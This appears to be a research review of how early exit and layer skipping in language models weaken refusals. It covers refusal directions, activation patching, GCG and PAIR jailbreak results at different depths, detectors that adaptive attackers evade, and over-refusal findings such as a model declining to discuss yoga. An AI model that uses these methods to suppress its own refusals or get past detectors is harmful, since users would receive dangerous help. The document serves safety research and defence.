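Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see at which layers a refusal becomes readable. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the first few layers gave meaningless output. Between layers 16 and 24, harmful prompts began to produce words with a negative tone, such as "sorry" or "unsafe", and harmless prompts produced positive ones. The last layers turned these into the opening words of an answer. The base version of the model did not show this pattern. Safety training therefore seems to link harm to refusal, using a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that the model could already make.

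They then tested this link by replacing the layer 23 state at the end of a harmful prompt with one from a harmless prompt, for the first word of the answer only. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 0.2% to 23.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 11.4% to 78.8% in Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weaker safety training. It rose only from 0% to 1.7% in Llama 2 7B Chat, probably because that model's later layers could still draw on the rest of the prompt and restored the refusal. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that weak jailbreaks disturbed the middle layers of well-protected models, but the later layers returned to a refusal. Early exit would skip the later layers that make this correction.

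*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) places the most important layers earlier. It compares the states of two harmless prompts with those of a harmless and a harmful prompt. In the first layers, both pairs are about equally similar, but then a gap opens. To find the edges of the band, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers up and watched how the number of false refusals changed. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the bands were:

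| Model | Safety layers | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6–12 | 32 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6–14 | 32 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 32 |

Freezing these layers during later fine-tuning preserved much more of the models' safety than fine-tuning every layer did, which is further evidence that these layers matter. But Baek points out that the paper tests few models, uses a private set of 721 prompts and includes no strong, varied jailbreaks.

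The base models that the researchers could check had no such gap, even though the probes worked well on base models. These results can both be true, because the comparison of pairs measures how similar two whole states are, while a probe can find a small difference between states that are otherwise alike. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and concludes that the lower layers process harmful and harmless prompts identically, which is more than the comparison can show. Most likely, a faint distinction exists almost from the first layers, and safety training makes the middle layers amplify it.

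If the band for Llama 3 8B is right, FlexiDepth never skips it, because FlexiDepth has routers only in the last 16 layers. Any loss of refusals under FlexiDepth would then have to come from changes in later layers.

### One direction for refusal and another for harm

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that much of this behaviour depends on one simple feature of the state. For a given layer $l$, they averaged the states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

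$$r_l = \bar{x}_l^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_l^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

If a state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Real states have thousands of numbers, and the difference usually involves many of them, but it still defines a single direction along which a state can lie closer to refusal or further from it. The researchers calculated a candidate direction at several token positions in each layer, then kept the one that controlled refusals best with the least effect on other behaviour.

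The researchers tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction from the state at every layer, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

The effect of removing the direction could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When the models had their default system prompts, removing the direction raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B but only from 0% to 22.6% in Llama 2 7B. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama 2's rate was 79.9%.

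The main limitation for early exit is that the experiment removed the direction from all layers at once. The result shows that the models need this direction to refuse, but not how many layers a model must run before the direction produces a refusal.

The refusal direction is also separate from the model's judgement that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds a second direction for harmfulness. According to the researchers' summary, the two are clearest at different tokens. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal states group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. A harmful request that the model is about to answer therefore groups with other harmful requests at the first position, but with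 requests the model will answer at the second.

To distinguish the two directions, the researchers followed harmless requests with the question of whether the request could cause harm. Models normally answered "No". Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. This is good evidence that the directions differ, but "No" is also a typical refusal word, so pushing along the refusal direction could have made it more likely whether or not the model classed the request as harmful.

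The position of the refusal matters for early exit because both tokens belong to the prompt. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last prompt token, and this word often determines whether the answer is a refusal. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 recorded refusals by Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". A system such as DREX runs the whole prompt at full depth, so it can take this word from the last layer and exit early only on later words. A system that also skips layers while processing the prompt risks changing the first word.

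### What the late layers add

The harmfulness and refusal directions also become less similar in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) finds them most similar around layer 12 and most different in layers 20 to 28, and it reports the same pattern in five model families. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal while the harmfulness signal remains.

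Measurements by Liu, He and colleagues fit this idea. Disguises that changed the framing of a request, such as role-play, reduced refusals by 41% but reduced probe performance in the middle layers by only 6%. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, the states of plain and disguised requests stayed fairly similar until about layer 25 and then diverged sharply. The researchers take this as the point where the attack overrides the refusal. But the last layers prepare the next word, so the states would diverge there anyway because one answer begins with a refusal and the other doesn't.

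Hoffend (2025) reports a similar pattern in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. He measured how much the state changed when a harmless prompt became harmful, beyond the change caused by rewording alone. For plain harmful prompts, this signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. These results can't show that late layers suppress the recognition of harm, because Hoffend did not test harmless requests with jailbreak-style formatting. In his published jailbreak example, the baseline is also the same request without the jailbreak text, so the signal reflects the added text more than the harm.

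Interventions show more directly that late layers affect refusals. In a Llama model, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reduced false refusals from 55% to 17.55% by adjusting the state at layer 30 alone. Swapping the output of single attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, only occasionally changed the decision, mostly in late layers. The paper suggests that refusal may be spread over many layers, which would explain why no single head controls it.

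Some late-layer effects concern only wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds two components of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. One has an effect from layer 9 onwards and the other, which relates to dangerous content, from layer 20. Removing the second at layer 31 turned refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings about the danger of the request. Early exit might produce similar warnings, and a judge that looks for standard refusal phrases could wrongly count them as compliance.

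### Using early layers to catch jailbreaks

If harm can be detected in the early layers even when a jailbreak succeeds, a defence can check for it there. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) built such a defence in *EEG-Defender*. Although EEG stands for "early exit generation", the system uses the early layers only to decide whether to refuse. If it does not refuse, the model runs in full to produce its answer.

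For each layer, EEG-Defender stores two average states, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts that the model refused. For a new prompt, each of the first 24 of 32 layers votes for the average closer to its own state. If the "harmful" votes reach a threshold (11 for Llama 2 7B, 12 for Vicuna 7B), the system stops and gives a standard refusal. Zhao and colleagues first tested the principle by training classifiers without any jailbreaks and then applying them to jailbreaks that had worked on the model. Accuracy was above 80% up to layer 12 and lower in later layers. This is better evidence that harm remains detectable than the three-way sorting by Zhou and colleagues, because the classifiers' training data contained no jailbreaks.

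With ten kinds of attack, the average results were:

| | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Harmless requests answered, undefended | Harmless requests answered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87.3% | 8.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 92.3% |

A rival defence that adds demonstrations to the prompt reduced attack success on Llama 2 to 3.4%, but the model then answered only 48% of harmless requests.

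The defence worked less well than average against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR still succeeded 40% of the time on Llama 2 and 30% on Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks and 7-billion-parameter models, and the attackers in the main tests did not adapt their prompts to the defence.

Sentinel, a detector that Liu, He and colleagues built from their map, is much less reliable against attackers who adapt to it. It combines the states of a few layers that respond to different disguises, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, it averaged 93.7% accuracy over four sets of prompts, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate safety classifier. An attacker who knew the detector's details beat a one-layer version every time, after an average of 13.1 optimisation steps, and got up to 58%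 of attacks past the full version. The paper's headline figure of over 94% accuracy under attack therefore doesn't apply to the strongest attacker it tested.

A detector could also protect an early-exit model, provided the model runs all the layers that the detector reads. Sentinel reads no layers beyond layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it reads layer 32 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, so an early exit there could skip only the last few layers.

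Another option is to read the harmfulness direction itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does this with a detector called Latent Guard. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also kept working after researchers had retrained the model to accept harmful requests, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it.

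### Three predictions for early exit

These findings suggest three different outcomes when a model stops early.

One possibility is that a model that exits early still recognises harm but does not refuse. In Llama 2 7B Chat, probes detect harm after about three layers, but refusal-like words emerge only from layer 16. An exit between these points could stop the model before it turns recognition into refusal. Ouro's results fit this prediction, because with half its loops it kept most of its maths accuracy but gave far more harmful answers.

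Alternatively, refusal and general ability may decline together. The logit lens gives meaningless words in the first layers for harmless prompts too, and a model that can't form a sensible answer can give little harmful help. This is consistent with the results for the shortened Qwen3-1.7B, which lost its maths ability while its harmful-response rate fell.

Attacks may depend on late layers as much as refusals do. If a jailbreak works by overriding a refusal near the end of the stack, an earlier exit could skip the layers where this happens. That would explain why *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* found that an automated attack rarely succeeded on Llama 3 8B at layer 15. In the same experiments, however, shallow exits had little benefit on Llama 2 7B.

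Moving the exit to an earlier layer should have these effects:

| Prediction | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Refusal gap on plain requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition survives, refusal is lost | Mostly holds | Shrinks sharply | Rises |
| Refusal and ability fall together | Falls | Shrinks at a similar rate | Falls as answers become useless |
| Attacks need the late layers | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Falls |

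To confirm that the model still recognises harm at the exit, researchers would also need a probe there, preferably with an intervention to check that the model uses what the probe detects. To confirm that attacks depend on the late layers, they would need to let the attacker design prompts for the early exit. An attack designed for the full model might fail at layer 15 only because it targets the wrong layers.

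More than one prediction can be true of the same model, depending on where it exits. It might produce nonsense at layer 4, comply with harmful requests at layer 14 and refuse normally at layer 28. Training can also move these boundaries. Since harm is detectable well before the middle layers, an exit module trained on enough refusals might be able to refuse from those early layers.

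## Tests of models that stop at a fixed layer

Stopping every token at the same layer is the easiest form of early exit to test, because it is always clear which layers ran. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Lass Najmuldeen and Seyedhamidreza Mousavi attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B at full depth and at Balcony exits after layers 15, 18 and 21. They concluded that shallow exits are consistently more robust to jailbreaks than deeper ones. Their data support this for Llama 3 but only weakly for Llama 2, and the shortened Llama 3 had also lost much of its general ability. Both backbones were probably base models without safety training. If so, the experiment can't show how early exit affects refusals.

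### Attack success at four depths

In *Balcony*, Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B generated long answers 1.9 times as fast when an early exit cut it to about half its size. They suggest that a cloud operator could choose the exit layer based on the number of incoming requests. If attacks work better at some exits than at others, such a service would be easier to attack at certain times of day.

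Najmuldeen and Mousavi used GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes them to make the model more likely to begin its answer by complying. They ran it for 150 steps on each of 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, and counted an attack as successful if HarmBench's judge scored the answer above 0.5. They optimised the string separately for each exit, which makes the comparison fairer.

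The results for the shallowest exit and the full model were:

| Model | Requests | Attack success at layer 15 | Attack success at full depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 4% (1–13%) | 28% (17–42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | AdvBench | 2% (0–10%) | 28% (17–42%) |
| Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 36% (24–50%) | 44% (31–58%) |
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 46% (33–60%) | 54% (40–67%) |

The paper gives no margins of error. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for 50 trials, calculated with Wilson's method. The intervals don't overlap for Llama 3, but they overlap almost completely for Llama 2.

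Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, and a request-by-request comparison would be more sensitive, since the same requests presumably went to every exit. But even that comparison could not make the Llama 2 difference statistically significant on either benchmark. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 18 requests at layer 15 and 22 at full depth. The most favourable case for the paper's conclusion is that the full model gave harmful answers to the same 18 requests and four more. If depth made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, which is too high to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. For Llama 3, with 2 and 14 successes, the same calculation gives 0.4% even in the least favourable case.

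A small effect in Llama 2 is still possible, since both benchmarks show an eight-point rise. Researchers would need roughly 580 requests per exit to reliably detect a difference between 36% and 44% with separate samples, and perhaps fewer if they compared the same requests at both depths.

The two middle exits of Llama 3 fell between these extremes. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 12% of requests at both layer 18 and layer 21. On AdvBench, it never succeeded at layer 18 and succeeded on 12% of requests at layer 21. So most of the rise came after layer 21, in the model's last 11 layers.

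### Resisting the attack or failing to answer

An attack can fail because the model refuses, or because it is too weak to write a harmful answer that would satisfy the judge. To measure general ability, Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran six multiple-choice tests at each depth, covering common sense, science and general knowledge. Averaged over the six tests, the scores were:

| Exit layer | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
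|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49% | 56% |
| 18 | 58% | 59% |
| 21 | 62% | 61% |
| 32 (full depth) | 71% | 64% |

Guessing would score about 33%, because two of the tests offer two options per question and the others usually offer four. At layer 15, Llama 3 had lost more than half of its lead over guessing, while Llama 2 had lost about a quarter. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Llama 3 fell from 62.1% to 31.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3 therefore became much harder to attack but also lost much more of its ability than Llama 2.

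Some of this loss may come from how the Llama 3 exits were trained. Jamialahmadi and colleagues also tested their own Balcony models on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Their smallest version of Llama 3 8B, which has about as many parameters as an exit at layer 15, scored 75.0%, compared with 80.1% for the full model. In the jailbreak experiments, the full model scored a similar 80.6% on PIQA, but the exit at layer 15 scored only 63.4%, and even the exit at layer 21 scored only 69.5%. For Llama 2, the two papers' smallest exits scored within a percentage point of each other.

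Najmuldeen and Mousavi argue that differences in training can't explain the contrast between Llama 2 and Llama 3, because they used the same exit layers, training text and training objective for both. But the same training setup can work well on one model and badly on another, and the PIQA scores suggest that this happened here. A better-trained exit at layer 15 of Llama 3 might be both more capable and easier to attack.

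Weak ability doesn't explain everything. At layer 18, the two models had nearly the same average score, but the attack succeeded on 12% of HarmBench requests with Llama 3 and at least 36% with Llama 2. Either the backbones differ in a way that affects this attack, or multiple-choice tests don't measure the relevant ability. The second is plausible because a model can pick the right option from a list without being able to write a page of coherent instructions. Jamialahmadi and colleagues included a test closer to writing, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On this test, Llama 3's score fell from 71.2% at full depth to 54.5% at their smallest exit, a much larger drop than on PIQA.

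Najmuldeen and Mousavi also repeated the six tests with each exit's strongest attack string added to every question. The scores barely changed for Llama 3. For Llama 2, the main exception was an easy science test, where accuracy fell from 61.7% to 48.2% at layer 15 and from 73.9% to 57.2% at full depth. They infer from the general stability that degraded ability under attack can't explain why shallow exits are more robust. But the experiment only shows that the attack string doesn't make the exits much worse, and layer 15 of Llama 3 was already weak without it. Elsewhere, they link Llama 3's apparent robustness to how little ability has formed by that layer.

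### What the attack loss adds

GCG works by reducing a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the compliant opening that the attacker wants. For a request $q$, an added string $s$ and a target opening $y$, the loss is

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid q, s)$$

A loss of 1 means the model gives the opening a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%. In both models and on both benchmarks, the attack reached its lowest loss at full depth, followed by layers 21, 18 and 15. The differences were small in Llama 2, where the four curves came close together after about 50 steps. In Llama 3, the loss at layer 15 stayed clearly higher than at full depth through all 150 steps and ended three times as high.

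The higher loss at layer 15 could mean that shallow exits are harder to attack, but it could also arise because an exit that predicts text poorly tends to give a low probability to any particular sentence, including harmless ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same optimisation with a harmless target. If the loss at layer 15 were also unusually high for that target, the original result would have little to do with safety.

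At the middle exits of Llama 3, the attack often seems to have failed after the opening. At layers 18 and 21, the final loss was fairly close to the full model's, so the attack had made the compliant opening almost as likely, yet it succeeded less than half as often. The shortened model may have started to comply and then written something too vague or confused for the judge to count as harmful, or it may have begun to refuse partway through. Published answers from each exit would help settle this.

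### The backbones probably had no safety training

The paper is inconsistent about which versions of Llama the researchers used. It calls the frozen backbone the "original safety-aligned model", but says they started from "pretrained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B", which would normally mean base models. It never names a chat version.

The test scores also suggest that Najmuldeen and Mousavi used base models. Jamialahmadi and colleagues built Balcony on the pretrained models, and their full-depth Llama 2 scored 69.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Najmuldeen and Mousavi's full-depth Llama 2 had the same score. For Llama 3, the two papers report 73.6% and 73.4%. A chat version would probably have scored differently, because further training usually shifts such results a little. The scores are not proof, but together with the wording they make base models more likely.

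If so, the model had few trained refusals for the attack to overcome or for early exit to remove. A base model might answer some of the 100 requests without any attack, and it might fail on others because it continues the text in another way, such as by adding more questions. The paper does not report how often each exit gave harmful answers to the plain requests. This baseline matters because if the full-depth Llama 3 already gave harmful answers to 20% of them, the attack would have added only 8 percentage points, and the lower rate at layer 15 would mostly show that the exit is worse at answering questions.

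The experiments also leave out harmless requests, so they give no false refusal rate or refusal gap. Even with a chat backbone, the results would not show whether an exit had become more careful or just worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Chat models could easily produce a different result. The Balcony modules were trained on Cosmopedia V2, a collection of synthetic educational text and stories that offers little training in refusal. The exits might therefore answer more harmful requests than the full model, even if they were harder to attack with GCG.

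Of the three predictions, the Llama 3 results best fit the prediction that ability and harmful answers fall together. They don't support the idea that attacks need the late layers, since that would require the exits to keep most of their ability. The results also cover only one kind of attack, GCG. Human-written jailbreaks and attacks in which another model rewrites the request don't depend on the same kind of optimisation, so exits that resist GCG could still be vulnerable to them.

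### Stopping early in an image encoder

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can also stop early in its image encoder, the stack of layers that turns a picture into lists of numbers called features. A small connecting network converts these features into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model reads them together with the user's words. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) took the features from earlier layers of the encoder than usual, but still ran every layer of the language model. Any loss of refusals therefore had to come from a change in the language model's input.

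The researchers tested the open models LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They studied LLaVA-1.5 in most detail. It combines a 24-layer image encoder with the 32-layer Vicuna 7B and normally uses features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Each test paired a harmful written request with a harmless, unrelated picture, such as one of a television or a city skyline. The researchers added no jailbreak text.

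In the published examples, LLaVA-1.5 refused a request for weapon instructions when it used its normal image features, but began to comply with the same request and picture when the features came from layer 18 of the encoder. LLaVA-NeXT did the same with features from layers 10 and 11. Llama 3.2 Vision's harmful-response rate varied irregularly from layer to layer.

For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers averaged the harmful-response rate over three groups of encoder layers. Llama Guard judged the answers, and three volunteers also rated a sample without knowing which setting produced each answer. The arrows in the table show the change after the repair described below.

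| Requests | Judge | Encoder layers 1–8 | Encoder layers 9–16 | Encoder layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 custom pairs | Llama Guard | 75.4% → 45.2% | 70.0% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 21.3% |
| 100 custom pairs | People | 29.5% → 17.5% | 55.1% → 20.0% | 66.0% → 12.7% |
| AdvBench with random photos | Llama Guard | 83.3% → 67.9% | 53.5% → 37.8% | 51.2% → 21.6% |
| AdvBench with random photos | People | 39.7% → 26.9% | 83.3% → 16.7% | 64.4% → 9.9% |

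These averages show that the rate depends on which layer supplies the features. They don't show how much early exit raised the rate, because the table reports the normal layer only as part of the last group.

Llama Guard found the largest number of harmful answers at the earliest layers, whereas the volunteers found the fewest there. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, but each rated only 200 answers across all the settings, so the individual percentages are rough.

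The content of the answers probably explains much of the disagreement. With features from layer 7, LLaVA-1.5 answered one request by saying only that it could make a bomb. Llama Guard marked this as unsafe, although the answer contained no instructions. The appendices to *Layer-wise Alignment* report that early exits sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent answers, and that Llama Guard once classed a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that the researchers also used, gave a score of 42 to a polite refusal that repeated the words of the request, compared with 1.7 for "I'm sorry" alone.

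The human ratings are more informative here, and they suggest that LLaVA-1.5 was most dangerous when it could still answer many ordinary questions about pictures. It answered 24.8% of these questions correctly with features from the first eight layers, 47.3% with the middle eight and 74.1% with the last eight. Human-rated harm rose in the same order on the custom requests but was highest in the middle group on the AdvBench requests. An operator who chose a late exit to preserve accuracy could therefore end up with a model that gives many usable harmful answers.

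### Unfamiliar inputs and a repair

Bachu and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to unfamiliar image features. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on features from one layer near the end of the image encoder. Features from another layer have the same size, so the model can process them, but they follow patterns that were not present in training. Combined with a harmful request, they can put the language model in an internal state that its safety training did not cover. The model may then still write fluent text but no longer refuse.

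The paper also describes the result as an uneven distribution of harmful information across the encoder's layers. This seems less convincing than the unfamiliar-input explanation, because the pictures, such as one of a sunflower, were harmless and mostly irrelevant to the requests. The unfamiliar-input explanation doesn't depend on the pictures containing harmful information, and it explains why changing an irrelevant picture's features can affect the answer to a written request.

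The choice of model may have made the effect larger. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a single internal state, Vicuna 7B lost most of its refusals, while Llama 2 7B Chat kept nearly all of them. A language model with stronger refusals might be less affected by unfamiliar image features. The changes in Llama 3.2 Vision show that the problem isn't limited to Vicuna, but the detailed measurements and the repair cover only LLaVA-1.5.

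To repair the model, Bachu and colleagues gave it more safety training with features from the intermediate layers, using a form of reinforcement learning called L-PPO. The model answers a harmful request, and a second model, trained on 160,000 human comparisons of answers, scores the answer. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting the size of each change and penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The image encoder and connecting network stay frozen, so the language model has to learn to refuse despite the unfamiliar features.

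The repair reduced harmful answers in every group of layers, and the volunteers' ratings fell along with Llama Guard's. On a third set of requests, Llama Guard's average rate fell from 50.6% to 10.5%. The model refused 4.7% of harmless XSTest questions before the repair and 4.0% afterwards, so the improvement did not come from refusing more in general. Its accuracy on questions about pictures fell by only half a percentage point. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, worked less well. On the custom requests, it reduced Llama Guard's average from 64.6% to 55.1%, while L-PPO reduced it to 38.0%.

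These results fit the unfamiliar-input explanation but don't prove it, because extra safety training might help whatever the cause. A better test would be to give a second copy of the model the same training with features from the normal layer. If that copy remained unsafe with intermediate features, unfamiliarity would be the likely reason. If it improved just as much, the original model may have had too little safety training.

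The method also repairs only one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues did not train a single model to be safe at every exit, and they warn that doing so might weaken the protection at individual layers or make the model less useful. A service that changes exits between requests would need such a model, or separate adjustments for each exit.

The same problem could arise in text-only models that skip layers. When a token skips some layers, the next layer to run receives a state that may differ from those it received in training. Even if all the layers that usually form a refusal still run, they may not work properly with the altered state.

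### Misleading examples and overthinking

Early exit can also protect a model from some kinds of bad input. People often give a model a few worked examples before their question, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the labels are wrong, the model may copy the mistake. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found in 2024 that this often happens in the later layers. With false examples, accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer and then declines, an effect they called overthinking. Exiting near the peak therefore gives more accurate answers than running every layer.

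Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) built a system around this effect in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They tested the ordinary and LayerSkip versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. They created misleading examples by mixing up the labels. They also replaced the real labels with neutral words such as "river" and "stone", because the models seemed to have memorised many of the original datasets.

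The system exits when the most probable label at a layer passes a confidence threshold, but never in the first half of the layers. In tests, the early layers were often very confident in wrong answers, so a confidence rule that could stop at any layer did not work. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the user's examples and answers from the question alone, using the full model. This zero-shot answer is the baseline for safety. "Safe" here means that the user's examples don't make the model less accurate, on average, than it would be without them.

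To choose the threshold, the researchers compare the error of the early-exit answer with the error of the zero-shot answer:

$$\ell_c = \ell_{\text{early exit, with examples}} - \ell_{\text{full model, without examples}}$$

For a classification question, each error is 0 or 1, so the difference is 1 if using the examples turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it corrected a wrong answer, and 0 if it did neither. The system then applies Learn-then-Test, the calibration procedure that CALM also uses, to find a threshold at which the average of $\ell_c$ stays below a chosen limit, $\epsilon$, on future questions.

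Learn-then-Test needs losses between 0 and 1, and earlier work on early exit met this condition by counting every negative loss as 0. That ignores the cases in which the examples helped. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the limit in the same way:

$$\ell' = \frac{\ell_c + 1}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon + 1}{2}$$

Suppose the examples make 8 of 100 answers worse, improve 12 and leave 80 unchanged. The average loss is (8 − 12)/100 = −0.04. With a limit of 0.05, the rescaled average is 0.48 and the rescaled limit is 0.525, so the threshold looks acceptable, leaving aside the extra margin that the statistical test requires. Under the older method, the 12 improvements count as 0, so the average is 0.08 and the same threshold fails.

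In the experiments, the average loss stayed within the chosen limit for all models and tasks. At a limit of 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than with the older method. The researchers also tested T5-Large, an older model, on questions about short passages, some of which were designed to suggest a wrong answer. The system returned to the zero-shot answer more often when the passage was misleading (3.0% of questions) than when it was helpful (0.9%), but it still used the great majority of misleading passages. When it did return to the zero-shot answer on a misleading passage, that answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

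The statistical guarantee covers the mixture of good and bad examples, not the bad ones alone. When Wynn and colleagues looked only at questions with incorrect examples, the average loss sometimes exceeded the limit, even with the older, more cautious method. They say their approach gives no strong protection against particular worst-case prompts. Like CALM's guarantee, theirs assumes that future questions resemble the sample data.

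### Why this protection doesn't carry over to refusals

When a prompt contains misleading examples, the model often has a good answer by the middle layers, and later layers replace it with a worse one. Stopping at a middle layer could therefore preserve a correct film-review label. Stopping at the same layer could also lose a refusal, because the middle layers may identify a request as harmful before the model has turned this into a refusal.

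The fallback is also of little use for a plain harmful request. The system can discard misleading examples and keep the question, but a direct request for help with a crime has no separate context to remove, so the zero-shot model receives the same request.

Averaging can hide lost refusals, as it can in CALM, and here gains elsewhere can also cancel them out. If an early exit turned 3 refusals in 100 requests into harmful answers but corrected 10 mistakes elsewhere, scoring both kinds of change with the loss above would give an average of −0.07, an apparent improvement. This offsetting makes sense for film reviews, where one error matters about as much as another, but little sense when a single harmful answer could matter more than many correct labels.

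The two kinds of robustness might overlap for some jailbreaks. An attacker can fill a prompt with invented examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add a real request at the end. If the model picks up this pattern in its late layers, as it does with wrong labels, an earlier exit or a second run without the examples could weaken the attack. Wynn and colleagues tested only accuracy, so this is a conjecture. Either approach would help only if the model could refuse the request on its own, without the examples, at the layer where it stopped.

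## Tests of models that skip layers token by token

Li and Harris found that Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with safety training, gave harmful responses much more often when it skipped layers token by token. They tested it on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, many of them disguised. Its harmful-response rate was 8.33% at full depth, 41.67% with FlexiDepth and 31.25% with a similar method called DiffSkip. A model that skips layers this way might still keep its refusals better than one that stops early, because a token that skips layer 20 can still run layer 32.

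*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduced FlexiDepth and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and conversation, none of which measures refusals. FlexiDepth averaged 102.1% of the original model's performance, while skipping from 2.0 layers per token on a common-sense test to 10.4 on maths problems.

*DiffSkip*, by the same three researchers (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), lets tokens skip only the feed-forward networks of the last 16 layers, while attention always runs. Routing depends on how attention has just changed the token's state, because the feed-forward network tends to change it in a similar direction. Both methods train their routers and adapters on Tulu v2, a general collection of 326,000 dialogues.

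### Most of the damage is under jailbreaks

Li and Harris report percentages, which fit the numbers of prompts in brackets below. SafeDepth is their own method for making layer skipping safer.

| Prompts | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful-response rate** | | | | |
| WildJailbreak (96) | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks (1,600) | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
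| JailbreakBench attacks (200) | 4.5% | 41.0% | 34.5% | 21.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests (159) | 3.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| StrongREJECT, plain requests (313) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| **False refusals** | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests (128) | 21.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| XSTest (250) | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 40 of 96 requests, compared with 8 for the full model. The 95% confidence intervals are 32–52% and 4–16%, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference. The difference is just as clear on the two other jailbreak sets.

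The change on plain requests is much smaller. FlexiDepth gave 19 harmful answers to the 159 plain HarmBench requests, up from 6, and 5 to the 313 StrongREJECT questions, up from 1. The StrongREJECT difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who tested FlexiDepth only on StrongREJECT would probably have concluded that its refusals were intact.

FlexiDepth got worse at recognising safe questions on XSTest, where it refused more of the harmless ones that sound dangerous (30 instead of 11). It refused fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests (7 instead of 28), but it seems to have refused disguised prompts less often whether or not they were harmful.

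These rates aren't unusually high for an open model. Qwen2.5 7B, running all its layers, gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the WildJailbreak requests. FlexiDepth removed most of Llama 3 8B's advantage over Qwen on this set.

### Answers that never stop

DiffSkip's results are harder to interpret because the model rarely finished an answer. On WildJailbreak, 91.7% of its answers ended in repetition, and the average answer was 1,022 tokens long, just under the 1,024-token limit. Only 4.2% of FlexiDepth's answers ended in repetition, so repetition can't explain its 40 harmful answers.

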